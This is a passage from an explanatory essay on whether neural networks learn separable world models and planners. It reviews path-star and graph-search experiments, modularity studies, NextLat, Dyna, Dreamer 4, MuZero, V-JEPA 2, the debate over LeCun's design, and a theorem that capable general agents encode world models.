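With standard training, all three networks did about as well as random guessing among the five arms. But when the experimenters supplied a random first node, the networks followed that node's arm almost perfectly, whether or not it led to the goal.

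The last two columns show the proposed remedies. "Teacherless" training replaces the revealed part of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the model can't copy from it. GPT-2 Large then learned the later nodes first, which fits the idea that it worked back from the goal. The smaller networks couldn't fit even their training examples with this method, and neither could GPT-2 Large when there were twenty arms. Writing the route backwards turns every step into a single look-up, but someone has to know in advance that this order is easier.

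### How much of this is about planning

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Arvid Frydenlund repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer, and none of 11 runs succeeded for any number of arms from two to five. They also failed when the model had to predict only the first node, which leaves no arm to follow. So the task is hard even without the cheat, and the cheat uses up the training signal that would have made it learnable.

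Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) found that small changes to the examples make the task learnable on small graphs with ordinary next-token training. One change hides some of the revealed nodes, and another lets the goal be any node on the arm. If the goal is 65, the model needs only one look-up to find 30, and once it can do that, a goal of 9 needs only one more. Varying the length of the arms also gives the model this kind of graded practice.

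The later paper also tests a version of the task that involves no choice. Before writing its route, the model had to list every arm's first node next to the same arm's last node. Models could identify which nodes were first and which were last but usually failed to pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing the arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan had conjectured that the same failure would affect tasks such as story-writing, where an author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it, but Frydenlund sees little reason to expect it in more complex tasks. However, none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew.

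Even if the hard part isn't planning in the strict sense, the failure still matters for planning. A network that can follow any arm has part of a world model, because it correctly predicts where each link leads. But it hasn't learned to chain several links together, which a planner must do to compare the consequences of its options.

Other training methods also solve the task on small graphs. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models reliably succeed on graphs with two arms when they are trained to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), small transformers that had to predict two tokens ahead learned to start from the goal and work backwards. On graphs with five arms, an eight-layer network showed the same patterns of attention, the operation that lets a transformer copy information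 from one position in its input to another. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure of next-token training to how the training proceeds, since transformers can represent the solution and more data doesn't help.

### Learning to search

In most street networks, unlike in a star, tracing back from the goal leaves several routes to consider. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used branching graphs with one-way links, no loops and up to 41 nodes. The model receives the links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path between them. A problem's *lookahead* is roughly the number of links the model has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

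They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples each, drawn from different kinds of graph.

- Random graphs rarely need a lookahead above two. The model that learned from them did badly on longer searches, including lengths that had occasionally appeared in its training.
- Star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms gave a model that did reasonably well on graphs built to require longer searches, but less well on random ones.
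- "Balanced" graphs made every lookahead equally common and gave rules of thumb no advantage. The model that learned from these was almost perfect on all three kinds.

The researchers then altered the network's attention weights one at a time to see which its answers depended on. They found that the network stores, at each node's position, a set of other nodes reachable from that node, and that successive layers merge these sets. If node 3 is in node 1's set and node 5 is in node 3's set, a merge adds node 5 to node 1's set. Each merge doubles the number of links covered, from one to two, then four, then eight. Crossing the ten-by-ten town from corner to corner takes 18 streets, so five merges would be enough, whereas a network that advanced one street per layer would need 18 layers.

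A network has a fixed number of layers, so there is always some distance it can't search in a single pass. In theory this limit is high, because the search distance can double with each layer. In practice, the networks didn't always merge the largest sets available. One trained on lookaheads up to 12 could manage 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

Too little depth doesn't seem to explain why the models failed to learn larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network 14 times at each graph size, and the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. They also trained networks of different sizes on graphs of 31 nodes. The larger networks made faster progress early on but didn't consistently need less training to solve the task.

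Writing out intermediate steps avoids the depth limit. A model runs all its layers again for each new token and can use the steps it has already written, so a longer text allows a longer search. Saparov and colleagues had networks predict the next node in a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew. With graphs of 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total was higher. Breaking each step into two simpler ones didn't help either.

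These networks were small and trained only on graphs. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models, or models with different training methods or architectures, might learn to search. Their experiments therefore can't show how far a current language model could search after extensive training in written-out reasoning.

Later work suggests that the layout of the graph matters as much as its size. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), models learned to judge whether one node could be reached from another. On grids, accuracy approached 100 per cent as the grids grew, partly because a larger grid supplies more training pairs and the model can compare the two nodes' positions. Graphs made of disconnected chains remained difficult. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports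 that path-finding models get much worse when they have to combine pieces of several known routes to reach a new destination.

### Little reward for half a planner

A planner's errors add up over a long plan, which makes good habits hard to beat. If a delivery robot's habits succeed on 95 per cent of its ten-move trips, for example, a planner that worked out all ten moves in advance would need each prediction to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time just to match them. Giving control to the planner would therefore make things worse until the model was very accurate, and training that proceeds by small improvements has no reason to do it. (A planner may also pick out the very plans that the model is wrong about.)

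The pressure is stronger where habits fail, as they do around a newly closed street. But if few training examples involve such failures, fixing them hardly lowers the average loss.

The essay *Convergence Towards World-Models* offers a reason why early habits might survive even after a system develops a good world model. In its hypothetical example, a system's rules of thumb develop alongside its knowledge of the environment. At first the rules can refer only to what the system observes directly, and later to more distant causes. Suppose one rule controls something that usually accompanies the true source of reward. By the time the world model includes the true source, this rule already earns most of the available reward. A more accurate rule would add little reward, so training may never replace the old one. A planner that develops under these conditions can search only the part of the environment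 that the system has modelled, and it may specialise in one subject, such as chess.

Overall, though, the essay argues that a system does well to learn as much as it can about its environment, because it starts out not knowing what its feedback depends on. The essay presents no experiments, and whether a system learns this broadly or forms habits probably depends on the training goal. Learning from a single reward favours habits, for the reason Millidge gives. A language model has a loss on every token, which pushes it much harder towards prediction, although simple local rules may still account for most of the improvement.

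### Why one loss need not produce two parts

Even a network that has learned everything it needs may not store it in separate parts, because the loss depends only on the network's output. For example, suppose the cart is in room 2 and the charger is in room 5. One network stores two activations, m = 2 for the cart's room and g = 5 for the charger's, and presses right if g − m is positive. Another stores their sum, u = 7, and their difference, v = 3, and presses right if v is positive. The two networks behave identically and have the same loss.

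To send the cart to room 1, the owner of the first network changes g to 1. The owner of the second has to change v to −1 and u to 3. If she changes only v, the cart turns left, but u and v then describe a cart in room 4 on its way to room 3. Someone who knew how the network combined the numbers could work this out, but nothing in training favored making it easy.

Some pressures do produce separate parts. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect when the first two inputs differed from each other and the last two did too. When that goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved worked but had no clear divisions. Kashtan and Alon also tried switching every 20 generations between that goal and detecting when at least one pair differed. Both goals need the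 same two comparisons, and the circuits evolved a separate part for each comparison and another to combine the results. They could then adapt to each switch with only a few changes.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved modular networks while keeping the goal fixed. Their simulated networks took eight pixels as input and detected whether certain patterns appeared in the left half, the right half or both. When the researchers selected for accuracy alone, the networks usually weren't modular. When they also selected for fewer connections, separate parts evolved for the two halves. Standard neural-network training doesn't penalize connections this way, though it often mildly penalizes large weights.

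Both experiments used problems whose parts barely interact until the last step. A goal and a world model have to interact throughout a plan, so it isn't clear that minimizing wiring would keep them separate. The changing goals are a closer analogy, since a town's streets stay the same when a driver's destination changes.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for the weights that trained networks needed for each part of a task. The networks often used different weights for different functions, but they tended not to reuse weights when a task needed the same function in two places. For example, a network that had to add two pairs of numbers learned addition twice. In navigation, the equivalent would be learning the same streets again for every destination.

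Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, started with networks already divided into modules. They found that this division didn't guarantee specialisation unless the modules had very few connections between them. Modules were more likely to specialise when the network had few resources and the features of its environment were separable.

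### Whether prediction can do without steering

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good prediction can require steering, a more basic problem that better training wouldn't remove. A physicist may have to design an experiment, then change course if the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about, and in what order, takes some strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

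Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a river crossing will flood tomorrow, and she has time to check one of two gauges. The upstream gauge would move her forecast to either 90 or 10 per cent, and the downstream gauge only to 60 or 40 per cent. Her expected logarithmic score is −0.325 if she checks upstream, −0.673 if she checks downstream and −0.693 if she checks neither. Choosing a gauge is an action, so how well she predicts depends partly on how well she acts.

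The two skills can still be separable. The forecaster's goal is accuracy, so she could choose the same gauges whether or not she wanted a flood.

Prediction and steering are harder to keep separate when someone forecasting a river's floods can also affect the river. If she controls a sluice gate upstream, she can get a perfect score by forecasting a flood and then causing it. A network that learns from a fixed collection of text can't change that text or choose which parts of it to see, so any steering it does has to take place in its own computation or in the reasoning it writes out.

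An opposing view of steering holds that apparent long-range planning in people is mostly a collection of separate habits, many of them copied from others. For example, a woman who starts paying into a pension at 25 may have joined because her colleagues did, rather than to steer towards an outcome forty years away. She can't have learned to do it from the outcome, because she hasn't reached it yet. People tend to copy those who have done well, so a culture can accumulate routines that serve distant goals even if few of the people following them have worked out why.

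If that is right, there may be no general planner that training could produce by extending simpler skills, and a language model could pick up planning routines from text much as it picks up phrases. However, this view rests mostly on introspection and does not easily explain plans that nobody has made before. It is also compatible with the experiments on rats and people described earlier, which involved only short sequences of actions.

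### What helps

Training on varied goals helps because it rewards knowledge that a system can reuse. In Frydenlund's later experiments, varying both the goal's position and the length of the arms worked better than varying the length alone. But with a fixed set of training graphs and the other original settings, varying the goal's position succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. This may be why an earlier team that tried the same thing found no benefit.

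More varied data also helps, but more data alone isn't enough. Saparov and colleagues trained models on the same number of examples from each kind of graph, and only the models trained on balanced graphs learned to search reliably. To build the balanced graphs, they had to work out which shortcuts a model could use and create examples where those shortcuts fail. This is much harder to do for ordinary text than for graphs.

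Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, changed the loss instead. Let h(t) stand for the activations in a transformer's last layer after it has read t tokens. Standard training asks only that h(t) give good probabilities for the next token. Next-latent prediction, or NextLat, adds a small network that receives h(t) and the actual next token and has to predict h(t + 1). The full loss is

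L = L_token + λ₁ · L_latent + λ₂ · L_KL.

L_token is the usual next-token loss. L_latent measures the distance between the predicted activations and the real ones. L_KL measures the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from the predicted activations and those computed from the real ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much L_latent and L_KL contribute to the total loss. The small network can also apply its prediction repeatedly, and the number of steps used in training is called the horizon. The transformer doesn't need the small network after training.

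The aim is to make h(t) a *belief state*, a summary that predicts the whole future as well as the full history would:

P(future tokens | h(t)) = P(future tokens | all tokens so far).

Teoh and colleagues prove that h(t) must be a belief state if the next-token probabilities and the predicted activations are both exactly right. In that case, h(t) gives the probabilities for the next token, h(t) and that token give h(t + 1), and so on to the end of the sequence, so nothing else about the past is needed. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this, because attention lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. The proof covers only perfect training, so experiments are needed to show how close a real network comes.

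One experiment used simulated taxi journeys through Manhattan, made up of random turns. Every model named a legal next turn 100 per cent of the time, but they differed on harder tests:

| Training | Valid routes for new pairs of endpoints | Same continuation after different routes to one junction | Valid routes despite frequent random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 65% | 85.0% |
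| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 64% | 95.0% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 71% | 95.0% |

A perfect world model would score 100 per cent on all three. NextLat's clearest advantage is in the middle column, which tests whether the model treats a junction as the same place however the taxi got there. On detours, it only ties with the method of predicting several tokens ahead.

The results are similar in Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. From 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, it can make 24 by dividing 90 × 8 by 50 − 20. Next-token training solved 33.1 per cent of the test problems, while NextLat with a horizon of eight solved 58.7 per cent. Predicting several tokens ahead solved 57.3 per cent at the same horizon, so most of NextLat's gain doesn't depend on predicting activations. With a horizon of one, the gap between these two methods was much larger, with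 NextLat at 54.8 per cent and multi-token prediction at 39.2 per cent. Many of the models' errors came in the last equation, where a model that had made a mistake earlier would write a false equation to reach the target.

NextLat also solved nearly all the star graphs in its tests, including some with seven arms, using the original 200,000 training examples. The benefit for general language models was much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. NextLat raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.82 to 59.21 per cent in the best case, but made next-token prediction on the training source slightly worse.

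A belief state still isn't a separable world model. When a taxi's destination affects its later turns, h(t) has to reflect both the taxi's current location and its destination. NextLat's loss rewards the network for tracking both, but not for storing them so that someone can change one without changing the other.

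## Building the world model and the planner as separate parts

Engineers can also build the separation in by training one component, the world model, to predict the environment and having another use its predictions to choose actions. They have to decide what the world model should predict. It could predict the full next observation, such as every pixel of the next camera image, which keeps details that a later goal might need but takes a lot of capacity. It could predict the next *latent state*, a compressed summary the network computes from its observations. Or it could predict only rewards and values and leave out anything that doesn't affect them.

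Designers also have to decide when planning happens. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *background planning*, which uses the model during training to improve a policy, from *decision-time planning*, which uses the model to choose each action. Background planning amortises the computation, which makes the system less flexible, as Millidge described.

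### Planning during training

The classic background planner is Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in the early 1990s. After every real move, a Dyna system updates its values, records in its model where the move led and what reward it earned, and then practises on a few moves drawn from the model. Suppose the cart starts in room 1 and gets a reward only when it reaches the charger in room 5. In the simplest kind of value learning, each update passes information back by one room. On the first trip, the cart therefore learns only that pressing right in room 4 is good. It learns the same about room 3 on the second trip, and about room 1 only on the fourth. With Dyna, the cart can replay its recorded moves from rooms 3, 2 and 1 after the first trip and learn all this without moving again.

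In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied this kind of practice to images in their paper *World Models*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their design as having three parts, each with its own loss. A vision network learns to compress each image and reconstruct it from the compressed version, a memory network learns to predict the next compressed image, and a controller learns to earn rewards in episodes that the memory network simulates.

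The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, train vision and memory together. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the world model encodes observations into latent states and predicts the next latent state from an action. It also uses small extra networks to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The systems train the world model on real experience and train the policy and values on imagined experience.

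*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the current version, Dreamer 4. It learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings, without interacting with the game during training.

1. The world model learns to predict the next frames, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers add an input for the current task, and small networks learn to predict the players' actions and the reward for each of 20 tasks.
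3. The researchers freeze the main network, and the policy practises in imagined episodes. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value network expected and less likely if it turned out worse, with a penalty for straying too far from the policy that copied the human players.

The network's wiring enforces part of the separation. The task input can read everything else in the network, but nothing else can read the task input, so changing the task can't directly alter what the model predicts an action will do. The separation is incomplete because the second phase adjusts weights that prediction and action share.

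The model got most of its predictive knowledge from watching. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model got 85 per cent of the benefit of having them all by one measure of image accuracy, and 100 per cent by another. When they withheld all the actions from two regions of the game that look very different from the rest, the model got 76 and 80 per cent of the benefit there by the same two measures.

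A person tested the model directly by trying to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside its predictions. The player could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that nobody had built. Such a model may look convincing as video but be useless for planning, because it fails to predict the effects of the player's actions.

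In the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, did so in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 also found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of episodes, which no earlier agent had learned to do purely from recordings. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find one.

However, a fixed sequence of prompts guided the agent from one intermediate task to the next, so it didn't work out the route to a diamond alone. It may have needed the prompts partly because training discounted distant rewards. Each step multiplied the value of a future reward by 0.997, so a reward 1,000 actions away counted for about 5 per cent of its full value, and one 24,000 actions away for almost nothing.

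### Planning before each action

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced Google DeepMind's MuZero, which plans both during training and before each move. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the true rules of the game, which its predecessor AlphaZero used in its search.

1. An encoder turns recent observations into a latent state.
2. A dynamics network takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
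3. A prediction network gives each latent state a value and a *policy prior*, a set of probabilities for which action to try.
4. A tree search runs many simulations, each of which follows actions through imagined states until it reaches an untried one, then passes the new estimate back up the tree.
5. MuZero picks an action according to how often the search tried it.

At each state in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest

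Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, P(a) its prior probability, N(a) the number of times the search has tried it, N the total for all actions, and c about 1.25. For example, suppose one move has a prior of 0.9, an estimated value of 0.5 and eight visits, while another has a prior of 0.1, an estimated value of 0.6 and one visit. Their scores are 0.875 and about 0.79. The search tries the first move again, although the second looks better so far.

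MuZero's training compares each imagined step with what happened in a recorded game. The predicted reward should match the real one, the predicted value should match the rewards that followed plus the value estimated by a later search, and the prior should match the proportions in which the search tried each action. Better search results improve the networks, so later searches improve too. No part of this loss requires the latent state to describe the board or the screen.

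Joint-embedding planners predict latent states too, but they leave rewards out. Yann LeCun proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) in 2022. An encoder E turns an observation o into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a predictor P estimates the embedding of the next observation o′ after action a. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a recent version of the loss, which in slightly simplified form is

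L = average of ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λ · R(E).

The term R(E) prevents *collapse*, in which the encoder gives every observation the same embedding and the predictor is always right without having learned anything.

The best-known planner of this kind is *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, and its designers then trained a predictor on a small amount of robot data, according to *RoboJEPA* (2026). The user gives the robot arm a picture of the desired result. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, predicts the embedding each would produce, and refines the sequences whose predicted embeddings are closest to the picture's. The robot carries out the first action, then looks and plans again. The robot could handle objects this way without any training on the particular task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning takes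 about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels.

Supplying a new picture is enough to change the goal, and the world model stays the same. But the picture has to show whatever the goal depends on. For example, a photograph of a closed cupboard can't be used to set the goal of putting a cup inside, because it looks the same with or without the cup.

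| System | What the model predicts | When it plans | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Next state and reward | During training | New rewards and more practice in the model |
| *World Models* | Next compressed image | During training | A new controller |
| Dreamer 4 | Next compressed frames, and rewards for 20 tasks | During training | A new reward predictor and more imagined practice |
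| MuZero | Rewards, values and policies | During training and before each move | Retraining, including the model |
| V-JEPA 2 | Next embedding | Before each move | A new picture |

Newer designs differ in how much planning they keep. *RoboJEPA* keeps a V-JEPA encoder and trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) instead trains the predictor together with a network that outputs actions.

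### How errors grow, and how planners find them

Long plans are less reliable even when a model's errors are independent, and the errors can also grow when each prediction builds on the last. For example, a model might predict that a robot driving one metre per step will move in a straight line, when the robot actually veers one degree further left at each step.

| Steps predicted ahead | Sideways error |
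|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 cm |
| 5 | 26 cm |
| 10 | 96 cm |
| 20 | 3.6 m |

Doubling the plan from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the error. If the robot observes its position and heading after every step, each new prediction is again only 1.7 cm off after a metre. This is why planners such as V-JEPA 2 carry out one action and then plan again. Replanning doesn't help when the robot can't undo the effects of an early action.

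Planners also tend to find a model's mistakes, because they pick the plan with the highest predicted value. Considering more plans can therefore make the outcome worse. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 10 points and the model values it correctly. Unfamiliar plans are all worth 8, but the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner considers ten unfamiliar plans, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 9.5 on average, so the planner will usually choose the familiar plan. If it considers a hundred, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 10.5 on average, so the planner will usually choose a plan that earns only 8.

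Hafner and colleagues took precautions against this when training Dreamer 4. Half of the recordings used in the second phase showed players accomplishing one of the tasks. The team trained the world model's predictions only on the other half, which were ordinary recordings, to keep it from predicting success too often. The penalty for straying from the human-like policy should also help by keeping the agent near situations that the recordings cover.

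### A model trained for value

MuZero's model has a further weakness, which follows from what it learns to predict. Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalised the idea in 2020 as *value equivalence*, which they defined relative to a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states. A model is value-equivalent for those sets if it correctly predicts the rewards from following any of the policies for k steps combined with the value any of the functions assigns at the end, even if it is wrong about everything else.

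For example, a van driver might earn money only at the bakery, which she can reach in the same time by passing either the park or the library. A model that treats the park and the library as one place predicts her earnings correctly whatever she does, so it works perfectly for planning how to earn money. But if a passenger asks to go to the library, the model is useless for planning the trip because it can't distinguish the library from the park.

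*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero achieves even the narrower aim. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a series of actions with the total those actions earned.

MuZero's predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew over longer ones, even when the actions came from its own current policy. The errors were larger for action sequences that the current policy was unlikely to choose. On the first two tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies. This limits what planning can find, because a search will miss a better policy if the model undervalues it.

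To see how much the model itself contributed, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values by playing out random moves in the model. They also tried replacing the policy prior with equal probabilities. Without the prior, planning worked to some extent on the pole, though much less well than with a perfect simulator, and failed completely on the spacecraft and in Breakout. With the prior restored, planning improved on the prior's own choices for the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout.

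The prior seems to protect the search from the model's mistakes. In the earlier example with two moves, the search returned to the familiar move despite its lower estimated value, and the model predicts familiar moves best. MuZero's success therefore depends on a model and a policy that suit each other, and neither would be easy to reuse alone. The three environments were fairly simple, and a different loss might produce a model that generalises better. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour didn't change much.

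### What planning adds

Hamrick and colleagues measured the contribution of planning by removing it from different stages of MuZero. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 per cent and the full system scores 100 per cent.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
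| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and when playing after training | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training, when it gives the policy better examples to copy and more useful experience. After training, the policy can do nearly as well without search on most tasks. Only Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) gained much from search at test time. Training with a search only two steps deep also gave reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban.

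More search could lower performance. When the trained agents ran 625 simulations per move, well above their normal number, their median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. Performance collapsed with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the prior. It also collapsed when breadth-first search used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model, so the problem was partly due to the value network, which was unreliable for moves the policy rarely made.

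Hamrick and colleagues tested the usual argument for a world model, that it helps in new situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and then gave them new mazes. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and then performance dropped sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but they still did much worse than agents trained directly on the test mazes. An accurate world model wasn't enough when the values and the policy guiding the search didn't generalise.

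Later results with MuZero were more encouraging. In 2021 Ankesh Anand and colleagues combined its planning with an extra loss for learning representations and a wider variety of training levels. This gave the best results at the time on new levels of Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. The same methods didn't reliably help a simulated robot arm with tasks that had new goals.

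In Dreamer 4, good prediction helped even without planning. An agent that copied human players did better when it started from the trained world model than from Gemma 3. Practice in imagined episodes then improved the agent further, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

Agents that operate computers can use a language model as the world model. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) includes one such planner, WebDreamer, in its comparison. For each of three candidate actions, the model describes three possible futures, and a judge scores each future ten times, for a total of 90 scores per decision. Overall, the paper finds that world models add little when the agents already have tutorials to follow. In its version of WebDreamer, the same language model proposes the actions, predicts the results and judges them, so the predictions may contain little that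 the policy couldn't already use.

### The dispute over LeCun's design

LeCun is the best-known advocate of building AI around a separate world model. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises his proposal as a system that learns to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, then plans with those predictions. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that no system with finite resources can be good at everything, so what matters is how quickly it learns something new. They see a world model as useful because it lets a system plan for tasks it hasn't practised. *VJEPA* also cites experiments in which planning without reconstructing observations matched or beat planning with reconstruction, particularly when rewards were rare or missing.

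In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) agree that agents need world models but dispute how LeCun would build them. One disagreement is about data. LeCun's side points out that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, compared with 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes in all the text used to train a modern language model. Xing and colleagues reply that most video is redundant, while text covers things no camera records, such as regret or the reasons for a past engineering failure. They would train on both video and text.

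LeCun also objects that language models are bound to go wrong eventually because they generate one token after another. The critics answer that a JEPA planner also uses its own predictions as inputs, so its errors can accumulate in the same way. They seem to be right, since the veering robot would end up just as far off course if its model predicted embeddings instead of coordinates.

The two sides disagree most sharply about the loss. Xing and colleagues prove that the JEPA prediction loss alone allows collapse, and that a loss comparing predicted observations with real ones rules out that failure. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the JEPA loss is never much larger than the reconstruction loss. It can be much smaller, so a model can score well on it despite omissions that the reconstruction loss would penalise.

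The proof about collapse is a weaker objection to working systems, which add a term or a training procedure to prevent it, though the critics consider these additions hard to tune. The point about missed details is harder to assess, because LeCun wants the model to ignore details that it can't predict. Ignoring leaves that move in the wind saves a robot effort, but if its next job is to rake them, it may need some of the details it ignored. Neither loss can determine which details future goals will require, and the critics' essay doesn't include experiments that compare the two losses.

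Finally, LeCun prefers planning before each action to training a policy by reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needs too many trials. Xing and colleagues respond that an agent can run those trials inside its world model. They add that planners like LeCun's typically look no more than 10 to 20 steps ahead and must plan again at every step. They would instead train a policy inside the world model and plan explicitly only when needed. Such a policy acts quickly and can pursue distant rewards, but the agent is more limited to the goals it trained on. V-JEPA 2 can take a new goal from a single picture, but it plans only a short way ahead. Dreamer 4 can play Minecraft for an hour, though it has learned only 20 tasks.

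## What an agent's behaviour can show

Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 have world models because their designers built them in. Many networks have no such component, and outsiders often can't inspect their activations and must rely on behaviour. A wide enough range of competent behaviour can reveal a lot. For example, someone who watched a taxi driver reach every address in town by the best route could draw most of the street map from her turns.

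Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can give it goals can extract its environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change. The agent can reach any state from any other. It always sees which state it is in, and it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. The cart's corridor meets all the conditions on the environment.

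A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be put in a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. "Fetch the parcel, deliver it, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer and raises the alarm.

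The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy would repair the machine or find the engineer 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to some maximum depth n, but assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

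Let P be the true probability of some transition, such as the cart's 0.9 chance of getting from room 2 to room 3 when it presses right. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Maximum goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
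| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 is uninformative for a probability of 0.5, because no estimate of it can be wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy on goals with a depth of 1,001 must still encode a fairly accurate world model.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014, even for an agent with no failures. Because the bound is larger than the probability itself, such an agent could treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

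### How a choice gives away a probability

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets on the same transition. Suppose an examiner doesn't know how often the cart's wheels slip. She gives the cart a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press right first, then press right in room 2 ten times in all, reaching room 3 on at most k of those ten attempts
- press left first, then make the same ten attempts, reaching room 3 on more than k of them.

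The cart can return to room 2 by any route between attempts. The first press only commits the cart to one of the bets. The examiner repeats the question with different values of k and records the first press each time.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First press of a perfect cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Left |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Left |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Right |
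| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Right |

The cart switches when k reaches 9, so the examiner estimates the probability as 9/10. That happens to be exactly right, although the theorem promises only an error below 0.095. (The first press counts as one sub-goal and each attempt as two, so ten attempts make a depth of 21.)

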